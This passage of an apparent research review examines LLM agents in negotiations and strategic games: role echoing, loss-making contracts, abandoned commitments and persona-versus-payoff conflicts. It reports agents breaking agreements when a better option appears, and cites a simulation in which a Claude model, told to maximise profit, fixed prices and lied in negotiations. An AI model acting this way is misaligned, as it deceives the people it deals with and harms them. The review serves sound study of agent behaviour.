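Three of the published hotel conversations show the same thing. The scores below use the formula and the $150 budget from the sample prompt and assume that all three customers had the same requirements. Each deal included Wi-Fi and the king-size bed the customer wanted.

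| Customer's model | How it spoke | Deal | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Like the hotel, before the booking | $160 with late checkout | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Like the hotel, after the booking | $140 with breakfast and late checkout | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Like a customer throughout | $175 with breakfast | −17 |

The Sonnet agent is the paper's example of an agent that keeps its role, yet it gets the worst deal of the three. Three hand-picked conversations aren't enough to show that echoing is harmless, and a customer who proposes packages on the hotel's behalf could plausibly end up overpaying. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing leads to worse terms for one of the parties. But they don't compare the payoffs of customers who echoed with those of customers who didn't, so we don't know how much echoing worsens a customer's deal, if at all.

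### How often agents changed sides

Echoing rates, averaged over the three sales settings, ranged from 5 to 70 per cent depending on which model played the customer. Where the table gives a range for sales, it runs from the model's best setting to its worst.

| Customer's model | Sales | Medical consultation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | none |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | none |
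| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5 models) |

GPT-4o echoed in 58 per cent of car sales, 25 per cent of hotel bookings and 17 per cent of supply-chain deals, so the rate in one market is a poor predictor of the rate in another. The two Llama models echoed less often than many larger models, so size doesn't explain the differences between models. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect the cause is differences in training.

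Reasoning reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7 per cent of conversations to 32.8 per cent, and the rates at low, medium and high effort were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. This fits the traces, in which the models think about prices and amenities but never about their role, so more of the same reasoning won't help them keep to it.

Customers echoed more often than sellers. The researchers attribute this to developers training models to serve customers, which gives a model far more practice as the hotel than as the guest. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The study used only three seller models, which the researchers describe as models that echo little, and that choice may explain part of the gap between the roles.

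On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, in conversations that lasted 9.6 turns. The prompt may lose influence as the conversation grows, but the timing could also reflect the stage of the conversation. Near the end, the parties confirm the booking and thank each other, and customer-service stock phrases come most naturally then. The Gemini 2.5 Pro customer in the table above slipped at this stage. Separating the effects of length and stage would take conversations of equal length in which the confirmation comes at different times. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, the models that echoed least, also did so earliest, at around turns 3 and 4, which doesn't fit a gradual loss of influence.

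About 93 per cent of all runs ended in a completed transaction, so a developer who tracks only completed deals would miss the problem. But the judge examined only those runs, so the study can't show whether echoing makes a deal more or less likely.

### Is the utility score to blame?

All the bargaining agents were told to maximise a score, so the study can't show whether they would echo less without one. The score also gives the customer no incentive to abandon its role, since it gains nothing by talking like the hotel and loses a point for every dollar it overspends. A customer that puts the hotel's interests ahead of its own therefore acts against both its stated reward and its role.

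If the payoff instructions do contribute, they probably do so through their wording. According to the sample prompt, the customer's score reflects the commission it will receive, and the customer has flexibility in pricing and room assignments and should increase the value of the booking. These instructions suit a hotel salesperson better than a guest. The minimal identity that accompanies them is just "You are a customer agent", which could easily mean a customer service worker. The stronger identity prompts remove that ambiguity but keep the references to commission and room assignments. A better test would rewrite the misleading phrases in one condition and remove the payoff in another.

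The medical consultations, between a doctor agent and a patient agent, involved no money. Most models did not echo there, and Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed far less than in sales. Both agents still had a utility score, which rewarded the doctor for thoroughness and the patient for getting its concerns addressed. But the setting also removed the conflict of interest and added a difference in authority and knowledge, which Shekkizhar and colleagues think protects the roles. Any of these changes could account for the lower rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money. Llama 3.1 8B echoed more often in consultations (30 per cent) than in sales (11.5 per cent).

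### Prompts, reminders and declared roles

Stronger identity prompts reduced echoing modestly in some models but didn't stop it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64 and 73 per cent whichever prompt it had, and the OpenAI models responded inconsistently. If an agent loses its role despite an explicit instruction to represent only the customer, better phrasing alone probably won't solve the problem.

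The researchers also tried an "identity refresh", in which a program added the identity instruction to the agent's own most recent message every few turns. Agents began to imitate the reminder and include it in their messages to the other side. One customer agent, already talking like hotel staff, confirmed the guest's booking, offered further help, and then added the line stating that it was a customer agent. The reminder looked like part of the agent's own speech and came after the agent had slipped out of its role, so this failure is weak evidence about reminders placed elsewhere, such as in the system prompt.

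The most successful remedy reduced echoing to about 9 per cent. It made each agent fill in two fields in every reply, first a short description of its role and then its message, so the agent restated its role immediately before writing to the other side. The other side received only the message.

That figure comes from 24 configurations using GPT and Sonnet models. The researchers left out the Gemini models because they had technical failures when combining tools with structured replies. The remedy was therefore not tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that echoed most. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 already echoed rarely, so comparing the 9 per cent with the overall averages of 33 to 38 per cent exaggerates the benefit. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

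### Transcripts with the wrong labels

Agents also change sides when there is nothing to bargain over. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) simulated conversations between a client with a worry, such as how to plan their finances, and a responder, with no payoff for either. Human annotators found echoing in 57 to 82 per cent of conversations when GPT-4o-mini played the client, 12 to 41 per cent when DeepSeek-V3.2 did, and 9 to 33 per cent when Qwen-Plus did, depending on the model playing the responder. Echoing therefore does not require a bargaining reward, though a reward could still make it more common.

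Luo and Laban propose three causes, one of which is a mismatch in how the software labels the transcript. Developers train chat models on conversations in which every message is labeled "user" or "assistant", and the model learns to continue as the assistant. When two models talk to each other, the simplest program keeps one shared transcript with fixed labels. If it labels the responder's messages "assistant", the client receives its partner's messages labeled as its own and may continue in its partner's role.

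Another proposed cause is the model's training as a helpful assistant. A client is supposed to ask questions, hesitate and push back, but developers rarely train models to do these things. A model playing a client may therefore return to its default character and give advice, which would partly explain echoing. The last proposed cause is feedback between the agents. Once a client has given advice, that advice is part of the transcript, and both agents may treat the muddled roles as normal and continue them.

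In one published conversation, a client who felt overwhelmed by financial planning asked the responder whether it had thought about making a budget, and later told it "I'm here for you." The responder's prompt forbade it to act overly supportive or therapeutic, so the client probably didn't pick up that tone from the responder. The model's default character explains this part of the failure better than imitation, which the word "echoing" suggests.

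To fix the labels, Luo and Laban store each message under a neutral name, client or responder. Before an agent speaks, the program converts the names to that agent's point of view:

*for the client: client → self, responder → partner*

*for the responder: responder → self, client → partner*

The words and their order stay the same. With this change, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. The researchers also asked clients, before and during the conversations, about their values, how they coped with stress and what motivated them. In most cases the answers drifted less from where they had started, but DeepSeek showed no reliable improvement on motivation.

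Eliminating echoing in every pairing is a striking result for such a small change, but Luo and Laban are inconsistent about how they checked it. They write that people checked every conversation that used the new labels, but in the caption to their results, they describe people checking only those that an LLM judge had flagged. On the ordinary transcripts, that judge missed about 14 per cent of the echoing that people found. If the caption is right, the judge may have missed a few cases with the new labels too.

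The three causes also remain hard to separate. Because the fix changes only the labels, the mismatch is the most likely main cause in these conversations, but clear labels could also weaken the feedback and give a model less reason to act as the assistant. Mislabelling probably doesn't explain the Salesforce results. The published code for the identity refresh labels each agent's own last message "assistant", which suggests that the transcripts already followed each agent's point of view, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two thirds of its sales conversations. Checking the labels is a good first step for developers because it takes almost no effort, but correct labels may not be enough.

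### Contracts worse than no deal

An agent can speak as a buyer throughout and still accept terms that no buyer should. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied this in a supply chain where a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a total payment. The seller makes the goods for $30 each and the buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. Their profits are:

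*seller's profit = payment − 30 × quantity*

*buyer's expected profit = 60 × expected units sold − payment*

The prompts gave both agents these payoffs and told them to reject any contract with a negative profit. Suppose a seller offers 60 units, roughly the average opening quantity when sellers moved first, for $2,700. A buyer with low demand who multiplies 60 units by $60 expects revenue of $3,600 and a profit of $900. But this buyer will sell only about 40 units on average, for about $2,400, and lose about $300 on the contract.

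Liang and Xu had nine models negotiate against copies of themselves, 240 times each, and counted the agreements in which either party expected a loss:

| Model | Loss-making agreements |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B, together | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |

The overall pattern fits poor calculation better than a pull towards agreement, although a model that gives closing more weight than the terms could also produce such contracts. The strongest models agreed in every negotiation and never at a loss, while the weakest three agreed in 96.8 per cent of negotiations and produced nearly all the bad contracts. Buyers, who have to estimate how much they will sell, were the losing party in 109 of 138 cases. The two worst models are the only two without reasoning, but they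 are also among the oldest, so the lack of reasoning may not explain their results.

The other 29 losses are harder to attribute to difficult arithmetic. In these, a seller accepted less than its production cost, which a single multiplication would have revealed. Most involved Qwen2.5-14B, which may have miscalculated, skipped the calculation, or put closing the deal ahead of profit. Liang and Xu point out that all of these lead to the same contract. They label the 138 cases as revenue or cost miscalculations, but the labels record which side lost money, not how the agent reached its decision. Asking each agent to state its profit just before accepting would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that correctly reports a loss and accepts anyway hasn't miscalculated.

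The experiment was also unlikely to reveal whether agents were too inclined to make deals. Production cost was always below the resale price, so a profitable contract always existed and agreeing was always the right outcome. A stronger test would include negotiations in which no price suits both sides. It could detect a bias towards closing like the one in Bergemann and colleagues' trained model.

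An agent can avoid losses and still serve its side poorly. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the seller kept only 8.6 per cent of the surplus, whereas GPT-5.2 sellers facing GPT-5.2 buyers kept about 62 per cent. Against the other two leading models, Qwen3-Max sellers kept 27.3 per cent on average. Only three of the 1,440 negotiations between models from different providers ended in loss-making agreements, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Liang and Xu describe its selling as passive. An accommodating default character is a more likely explanation than poor calculation, because the model otherwise handles the contract arithmetic well. However, this character seems to come out only when the model sells, since it did well as a buyer.

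Agents that accepted a loss went against both their explicit instructions and their stated payoff, so these failures don't show reward overriding a role.

### Commitments that agents abandon

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), breaking an agreement can benefit an agent, or at least appear to. Two agents share a limited supply of resources, such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that turn certain combinations into points. They exchange up to five messages each and then separately buy what they want. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any resource (an "overdraw"), both get nothing for that round. The main experiment consisted of 720 four-round games played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

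An LLM judge looked for abandoned commitments, in which an agent publicly commits to a specific plan and then does something materially different without warning. It found them in 17.1 per cent of all rounds and 41.7 per cent of overdrawn ones. On a sample of 40 rounds, its agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.63, so these are reasonable estimates but not exact counts. By these estimates, a little under two fifths of rounds with an abandoned commitment ended in an overdraw. The rest avoided the penalty, and some even reached the best possible joint result.

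In one example, an agent lost by breaking its own deal. It proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner, a GPT-5 mini agent, accepted and bought exactly that. When the proposer came to buy, it worked out in its private notes that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, for 18 points instead of 9, so it bought 10. Together the agents had claimed 12 wood from a supply of 10, and both scored zero.

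Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" because the agent calculated a new purchase without referring to the agreement. In its notes, the agent assumed that its partner had bought "5-8 stone as discussed", so it remembered roughly what its partner would do with the stone but not what its own promise implied for the wood. In other cases the agent openly went back on its offer once it noticed a more rewarding option.

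Inability to solve the problem doesn't fully explain why agents abandon commitments, because the researchers used only scenarios that every model could solve alone with all the information. Not knowing the partner's needs doesn't explain much either. When the researchers showed Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each other's projects from the start, rounds with conflicting ideas about the task fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent, but rounds with abandoned commitments fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent.

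Too much eagerness to agree could still be part of the problem, if agents accept plans without checking whether they intend to carry them out. The differences between models give this idea little support. The overdraw rates below come from games between copies of the same model, while the last column shows how often each model accepted a partner's explicit proposal:

| Model | Overdraws, conflicting goals | Overdraws, compatible goals | Proposals accepted |
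|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 22.7% | 3.8% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 6.3% | 44% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 38.8% | 16.3% | 32% |

Sonnet accepted the most proposals, but Qwen overdrew the most. This is weak evidence because it covers only three models. Overdraws are also a rough measure of abandoned commitments, since agents can overdraw without having promised anything.

The table gives some evidence that reward plays a role. Overdraws were several times as common when the agents' best individual plans conflicted, which is also when an agent can gain most by taking more than its agreed share. But conflicting goals also leave fewer workable plans, so honest agents would make more mistakes too. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to separate failures of coordination from deliberate defection. One way would be to keep the agreement and the supply fixed and vary only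 how many points an agent could earn by breaking its promise. If agents broke their promises more often when they could earn more points, forgetfulness alone couldn't explain it.

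## When persona and payoff conflict, which one wins?

In a sale, the payoff usually rewards a buyer for acting like a buyer, so most of the agents described so far had little to gain by abandoning their personas. In the environmental policy games mentioned earlier, persona and payoff sometimes favour different actions. Manoranjan and Gaikwad put a persona and a payoff table in the same prompt and removed each in turn for comparison. However, their agents don't bargain, since each makes a single choice without talking to the others. The experiment also varies only whether agents can see their payoffs, not the size of those payoffs. The results are more mixed than the paper's title, *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, suggests.

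### Four stakeholders and a payoff table

Each game has four agents, all using the same model. Every agent chooses between a pro-environmental action and an alternative that saves money or effort:

| Agent | Pro-environmental action | Alternative | Assigned persona, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Clean production | Pollute | Prefers profit and flexibility, but repeated scandals could bring harsh regulation |
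| Government | Regulate | No new rules | Balances welfare, growth and political costs; inaction risks future crises |
| Activist | Campaign | Save resources | Presses for ambitious climate action; silence risks losing momentum |
| Citizens | Buy green products | Buy cheap products | Green products cost more now but lead to cleaner communities |

Each of the 53 scenarios has a story, such as a debt crisis or a youth revolt, and payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran them in four conditions, with or without personas and with the payoffs shown or hidden. Agents that couldn't see the payoffs had to infer them from the story. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small by current standards. Each model played every scenario five times per condition.

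The researchers judged whether agents followed their payoffs by checking whether the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. In 41 scenarios, the combination in which everyone chooses the pro-environmental action is an equilibrium. In the other 12, the opposite combination is an equilibrium instead: the industrialist pollutes, the government and the activist do nothing, and citizens buy cheap products. The researchers call this outcome the Tragedy of the Commons, the usual name for people ruining a shared resource by each pursuing their own interest. The payoffs in these 12 scenarios put the most pressure on the personas, especially the activist's.

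In the debt-crisis scenario, the industrialist's payoffs include the following:

| What the other three do | Pollute | Clean production | Gain from polluting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation, no campaign, cheap products | 15.0 | −0.5 | 15.5 |
| No regulation, campaign, cheap products | 13.5 | −0.5 | 14.0 |
| Regulation, no campaign, cheap products | 12.0 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Regulation, campaign, green products | 9.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

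Polluting gives the industrialist a higher payoff in all eight cases. Its lowest payoff from polluting (9.5) is more than three times its highest payoff from clean production (3.0). The all-green combination isn't an equilibrium, because the industrialist would gain 6.5 points by switching to pollution. In the Tragedy, it would lose 15.5 points by switching to clean production. The researchers set the other three agents' payoffs so that they have no reason to switch either, which makes the Tragedy an equilibrium.

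An industrialist whose persona ruled out polluting would give up between 6.5 and 15.5 points by staying in character, depending on what the other agents did. It wouldn't need to predict their choices to know that polluting would score higher, so the scenario is a fairly easy test of whether an industrialist follows its payoff.

### Neither the equilibrium nor the green outcome

The results for the 12 scenarios come from 60 runs per model and condition:

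| Persona | Payoffs | Equilibrium, Qwen-7B | Equilibrium, Qwen-32B | All four agents choose green (range across the four models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hidden | 6.7% | 0% | 28–58% |
| Yes | Shown | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No | Hidden | 6.7% | 0% | 15–27% |
| No | Shown | 65% | 90% | 0% |

Agents with personas almost never reached an equilibrium, even when they were shown the payoffs. Without personas but still shown the payoffs, Qwen-7B reached one in 39 of 60 runs and Qwen-32B in 54. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that a persona suppresses behaviour that follows the payoffs.

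Llama and Mistral never reached an equilibrium in any condition. They failed even without a persona, so their failure with one isn't evidence that identity overrode an incentive. They may be poor at using a table of 16 combinations. The evidence for the paper's main claim in these scenarios therefore comes only from the two Qwen models.

The last column of the table also counts against a strong version of the claim. When agents with personas couldn't see the payoffs, all four chose the pro-environmental action in 28 to 58 per cent of runs. When they could see the payoffs, some agents chose it and others didn't in every game, whichever model was used. The payoffs must therefore have changed some agents' choices despite their personas.

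A game counts as a failure to reach equilibrium if only some of the agents follow their payoffs. If the activist campaigned every time, as its persona suggests, the equilibrium rate would be zero even if the other three always chose their highest-scoring action. In one published example, a Qwen-7B agent with an industrialist persona, shown the payoffs, chose to pollute because that would earn 15 or 14 points, while clean production would earn little or lose money. That choice fits both its payoffs and its persona's interest in profit, but the game could still count as one in which persona overrode payoff.

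Counting each agent's choices separately would show which agents kept to their personas. The paper's appendix reports that agents with personas chose pro-environmental actions 20 to 59 per cent of the time in these scenarios, depending on the model. But it also reports a rate near zero for every model when agents had no personas and were shown the payoffs. If these figures count individual choices, Llama and Mistral should have landed in the Tragedy nearly every time in that condition, but they never did.

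The appendix is also inconsistent about which equilibrium the Qwen agents reached. One breakdown lists no Tragedy in any run, while another counts every equilibrium in the 12 scenarios as a Tragedy. It is safer to read 65 and 90 per cent as the rates at which agents reached an equilibrium of any kind. In the debt crisis, at least, the industrialist pollutes in any equilibrium, because polluting always gives it a higher payoff.

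Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report that over 99 per cent of the equilibria reached with personas were green. The design nearly guarantees this result, so it is not strong evidence that personas steer agents towards the environment. The green outcome is never an equilibrium in the 12 scenarios, so all green equilibria come from the other 41, where agents with personas reached equilibrium in 75 to 100 per cent of runs.

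Those 41 scenarios cast doubt on the idea that Qwen-32B simply follows its payoffs once the persona is gone. Without personas, it reached the green equilibrium in 96.1 per cent of runs when the payoffs were hidden but an equilibrium in only 16.6 per cent when they were shown. An agent that maximised its payoff and expected the others to do the same should do well whether the equilibrium required selfish choices or cooperation. Qwen-32B did well only when it required selfish choices. It may have taken the payoff table as a cue to play selfishly, or expected the other agents to do so.

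### What else changed when the persona was removed

An agent with a persona reads a description of its stakeholder and then an instruction to decide on a concrete action. An agent without one reads that it is a player in a strategic game and should choose "based on the payoff information provided". Removing the persona also adds an instruction to follow the payoffs, which could explain part of the jump from 0 to 90 per cent.

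The paper describes these prompts inconsistently. Its main text says that agents keep their role names in every condition, but the published prompt replaces "Industrialist" with a player number. Another part of the appendix says that the researchers told agents without personas to choose by "best response Nash equilibrium reasoning", and told agents who could see the payoffs to identify an equilibrium. If so, showing the payoffs also changed the instructions, and the Qwen agents' rates of 65 and 90 per cent come from the condition with the strongest instructions to find an equilibrium.

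A fair comparison would keep the persona and add the same instruction. One of Manoranjan and Gaikwad's seven versions of the persona condition does almost exactly this. It tells agents that their primary objective is to maximise their numerical payoff and that the persona should affect only the style of their reasoning. The paper doesn't report what agents did under this version. It reports only how many different outcomes the seven versions produced in each scenario, which averaged 2.2 to 2.4 and reached as many as five. If agents given this version reached equilibrium about as often as agents without personas, the missing instruction would explain most of the effect. If they still almost never reached it, the claim that identity overrides incentives would be much stronger.

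The payoffs were the same in every version, so the variety of outcomes shows that the wording of a persona matters. Another version describes the industrialist as a profit-maximising executive who sees regulation as a threat. Its results would be useful for a different reason, because this persona and the payoff both favour pollution.

### An industrialist who won't pollute

In the main experiment, the industrialist is supposed to balance profits and public scrutiny. It prefers profit, but fear of a scandal is a legitimate reason for it to choose clean production. An industrialist that doesn't pollute may therefore still be in character, and its stated reasons are more informative than its choice.

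In another published example, a Qwen-7B industrialist with hidden payoffs faced an economic crisis in which the government had suspended enforcement of its regulations. The agent chose clean production even though it noted that polluting would bring higher short-term profits. Some of its reasons fit the persona, such as damage to its reputation and future penalties. But it also appealed to ethics and said that its role as an industrialist required it to consider sustainability and corporate responsibility. The persona mentions none of these. To the extent that these reasons determined its choice, the agent followed neither its payoff nor its persona.

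The model's default character is a likely source of these reasons. Without personas or visible payoffs, all four agents chose the green action in 15 to 27 per cent of runs, although the Tragedy was the equilibrium. Personas raised this rate in every model, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. The descriptions of the activist and the citizens openly favour green choices, so part of the increase probably comes from agents following their personas. The baseline is also a little odd, since the prompt told these agents to choose using payoff information they didn't have. Still, the models seem to lean towards green choices even without assigned personas.

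In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offer a hypothesis that could explain how a default character shows through an assigned one. On their account, a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, which refines one character, the Assistant, and makes it the one users normally meet. This further training may also make the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, including the words of other characters. They call this possibility "persona leakage".

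Their main evidence for it comes from a coin-flip test. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than answer, an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between two requests. Heads meant working out a dice probability, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. Claude continued with heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, it gave a much higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, whereas the same model before its training as an assistant usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

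The coin was fair and the user had no preference between the tasks, so Claude's own preferences seem to have affected text that wasn't in Claude's voice. Besides leakage, Marks and colleagues consider that the model itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, or that it may have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Under any of these explanations, an industrialist played by such a model could favour the environment more than its description implies. But the coin-flip experiment involved no assigned persona or payoff, and the researchers are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains, so applying it to the policy games or to bargaining is speculative.

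The guess can be tested. If the model's default character affects the personas it plays, a generous persona should last and a ruthless one should soften, with or without a reward. If the payoff causes the change, both personas should move towards whatever behaviour it favours.

### Selfish characters who share

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues et al., 2026) provides a partial test, using twenty characters who range from saintly to selfish. They include Miguel, a student who refuses to take advantage of anyone even if he loses by it, and Pedro, a car salesman who lives on commission and always thinks of his own profit. Each character played 15 rounds against a partner controlled by GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona and no instructions about strategy. In each round, the two players talked and then chose at the same time whether to split or steal.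 If both split, they earned 3 points each, and if both stole, they earned 1 each. If only one stole, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing.

Four open models played all 20 characters at two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's wording is), for a total of 160 sessions and 2,400 rounds. Both players split in about 74 per cent of rounds. In fewer than 11 per cent, one player stole while the other split. Mutual splitting was the most common outcome for every group of characters, including the self-interested ones.

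Personas made some difference. Trusting, generous and dutiful characters shared most consistently, while self-interested ones stole more often. The "analytical" group stole most from a partner who split, but it contained only two characters, one emotionally detached and the other fond of risk. The groups are rough because Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the characters by personality traits. It put a character who trains to win and always wants to be ahead in the same "principled" group as a teacher who always keeps her word.

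At first sight this matches the leakage prediction: cooperative characters stayed cooperative, and selfish ones softened. But in a repeated game, a selfish player also has a reason to share. In any single round, stealing earns more whatever the partner does. Over 15 rounds against a partner who starts by splitting and then copies the agent's previous choice, the totals are:

*always splitting = 15 × 3 = 45*

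*always stealing = 5 + 14 × 1 = 19*

*splitting until the last round, then stealing = 14 × 3 + 5 = 47*

An agent that always steals would collect 75 points against a partner that always splits. But an agent can't know in advance which kind of partner it has, so even a car salesman who cares only about his own earnings could sensibly start by splitting. The high rate of splitting therefore doesn't show that agents ignored their payoffs.

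The last round is a cleaner test if the agent knows it is the last, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. If Pedro still splits, he gives up 2 points when his partner also splits, though his persona gives him no reason to. If Miguel steals, he has put the payoff ahead of his persona. Comparing their choices in that round would be more informative than comparing their averages over all 15.

The choice of model seems to have mattered at least as much as the persona. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 3B split in every round of most of their sessions. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B varied more and often responded to the partner's last move, for example by refusing to split again after a theft. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that these default tendencies make it hard to isolate the effect of the personas. They did not run the tested models without personas, which would have measured the defaults directly,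 and they never changed the payoffs. The partner, GPT-4.1 mini, had no persona and must have split in at least 74 per cent of rounds. This hints at how a model behaves without a persona, but GPT-4.1 mini was also in a game where sharing could be rewarded.

### A trait that is dangerous to show

Most models are accommodating by default and inclined to split, so they can easily keep a cooperative persona. A nervous persona is harder to keep because assistants normally sound calm. *MafiaPersona* (2026) tests nervous agents, among others, in the game Mafia, where a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the others try to find them and vote them out. Each of the seven agents has an assigned persona, and speech that reveals the persona's traits lowers the agent's chance of survival.

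Agents with a highly neurotic persona sounded more nervous in all five model families, by between 1.80 and 4.07 standard deviations. By convention, a difference of 0.8 is large. The trait remained easy to detect even though it lowered the agents' payoffs and did not match how an assistant usually sounds. This counts against a strong form of the leakage hypothesis, in which the default character overrides any trait that differs from it.

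The other results are weaker. The researchers registered 102 predictions in advance about how personas would affect behaviour, and about two thirds were correct. Two independent methods of identifying an agent's persona agreed 26.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. An agent can evidently keep a single strong trait without its whole persona being recognisable.

*MafiaPersona* also compares agents' speech with the reasoning they wrote before speaking, using 697 reasoning traces. Some signs of the persona appeared only in the reasoning, and agents' speech showed more impression management than their reasoning did. An agent that sounds calm may therefore still be keeping its persona. A nervous person accused of belonging to the mafia would also try to hide their nerves, so a judge who reads only the messages would mark the agent down for behavior that may fit its character.

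The large effects show that the trait persisted despite the danger, but not how much the danger weakened it. The game also penalises how an agent speaks, rather than what it chooses, as the policy games do. Agents may be more willing to keep sounding nervous than to give up 15 points, or less willing, but the two experiments are too different to tell which.

### Labels with nothing to gain

The policy games changed the agents' names along with their descriptions, and a name can affect choices by itself. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents no character, values or individual payoff. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five families of open models such as Qwen and Gemma, had to reach a joint decision by voting. In one game the group had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes, and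 in another it had to agree on members to remove. Each group succeeded or failed together.

In some runs, agents saw labels showing their own and each other's model family. They then became more likely to adopt the votes of agents with the same label, and the groups split into factions. Across the voting games, labelled groups took 30 per cent more rounds on average, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. Success fell further in some settings. When 12 agents had to remove members, labelled groups succeeded only 61 per cent as often as unlabelled ones.

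When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions mostly followed the false ones, and arbitrary colours such as teal and coral also produced factions. Factions appeared in all 24 main experiments with visible labels and in none of the 12 without them. In a further test, the groups answered difficult science questions by electing a leader whose answer counted for everyone. Labels made the groups correct about 10 per cent less often, even though an agent gained nothing by backing a leader of its own family.

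Del Giudice and colleagues show that identity information can make agents worse at a goal they all share, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to act on their identities. They don't show that personas outweigh payoffs, because no agent had to choose between its identity and its own reward. Still, their finding makes it more likely that the change from "Industrialist" to "Player 1" matters in the policy games. One of Manoranjan and Gaikwad's seven prompt versions gives each agent only the name of its role. Comparing it with the full descriptions would separate the effect of the name from that of the character.

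### What favours the persona and what favours the payoff

An explicit instruction to pursue the payoff probably matters most. In the 12 scenarios where the Tragedy was an equilibrium, the Qwen agents reached an equilibrium in most runs only when they saw the payoffs and had been told to choose by them. Larger models can also respond strongly to such an instruction. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business and maximise its profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs, although developers train assistants like Claude to be honest. Default character is evidently not a reliable defence against a profit instruction. However, the example includes no comparison without the instruction, and a profit-seeking business is also a kind of persona, so the payoff and the role favoured the same conduct.

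Bargaining prompts often contain a role, a payoff formula and an order to maximise the score, as in the echoing experiment. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's main conditions, the agents with personas got no such order, so the finding that personas suppress payoff-seeking may not apply to a typical buyer agent. The best guess is that an order to maximise shifts the balance towards the payoff, but the size of the shift is unknown.

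Clear instructions about behaviour probably help an agent keep its persona. An industrialist who balances profit against scrutiny can justify either action, so that description barely constrains the choice. In *MafiaPersona*, the prompt describes a trait, the behaviour that goes with it and how it applies in the game, which leaves less room for interpretation. The strong effects there fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because a study of nervous speech and a study of polluting differ in too many other ways. For the same reason, a bargaining agent told to "refuse any price above $60" should keep its persona more reliably than one told to "be tough".

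An agent is also more likely to keep its persona when the persona matches the model's default character or when keeping it means giving up little payoff. Both were true of the generous characters in Split or Steal, so their consistency is weak evidence that agents can keep a persona when rewarded for dropping it.

The effect of the payoff table's features is harder to judge. In principle, an agent should find it easier to follow the payoff when one action is best whatever the others do, as in the debt crisis, than when it has to predict what they will do. Consistent with this, Qwen-32B did much better in the scenarios that reward polluting than in those that require cooperation. But the scenarios also had different stories, and most of the payoff tables aren't published, so an easier calculation is only one possible reason.

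The models differ too much to support a general answer. When the payoffs were shown, removing the personas lowered Llama's equilibrium rate in the 41 green scenarios from 99.5 to 93.2 per cent, but Mistral's fell from 90.2 to 50.2 and Qwen-32B's from 74.6 to 16.6. In the other 12 scenarios, the larger Qwen model followed the payoffs more often than the smaller one, which might suggest that stronger models are more sensitive to incentives. But this is one comparison within one family, and the Split or Steal results show no simple pattern by size. Phi-4, the largest model there at 14 billion parameters, and Ministral, at 3 billion, both nearly always shared.

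A higher payoff doesn't have to work against personality, and in people it can bring personality out. Leon and colleagues cite an experiment by Lönnqvist and colleagues (2011) in which people played a similar game for either real or hypothetical rewards. The players' personalities predicted their choices only when the rewards were real. The points in an agent's prompt are closer to hypothetical rewards, since the model receives nothing for scoring them unless developers use the score for training.

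## Does an assigned personality change the deal or only the tone?

In the policy games, an agent's character could affect only its choice between two actions. In a negotiation, it can affect the wording of a message, the offer attached to it, or both. A harsh buyer might insult the seller but pay the same $62 for the bicycle as a polite buyer. Or it might write politely but refuse to go above $55.

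Most experiments on this question keep the payoff fixed and vary the personality. They can show that a personality influences a deal, but not whether an agent would keep that personality if it were rewarded for dropping it.

### Adjectives, descriptions and labels

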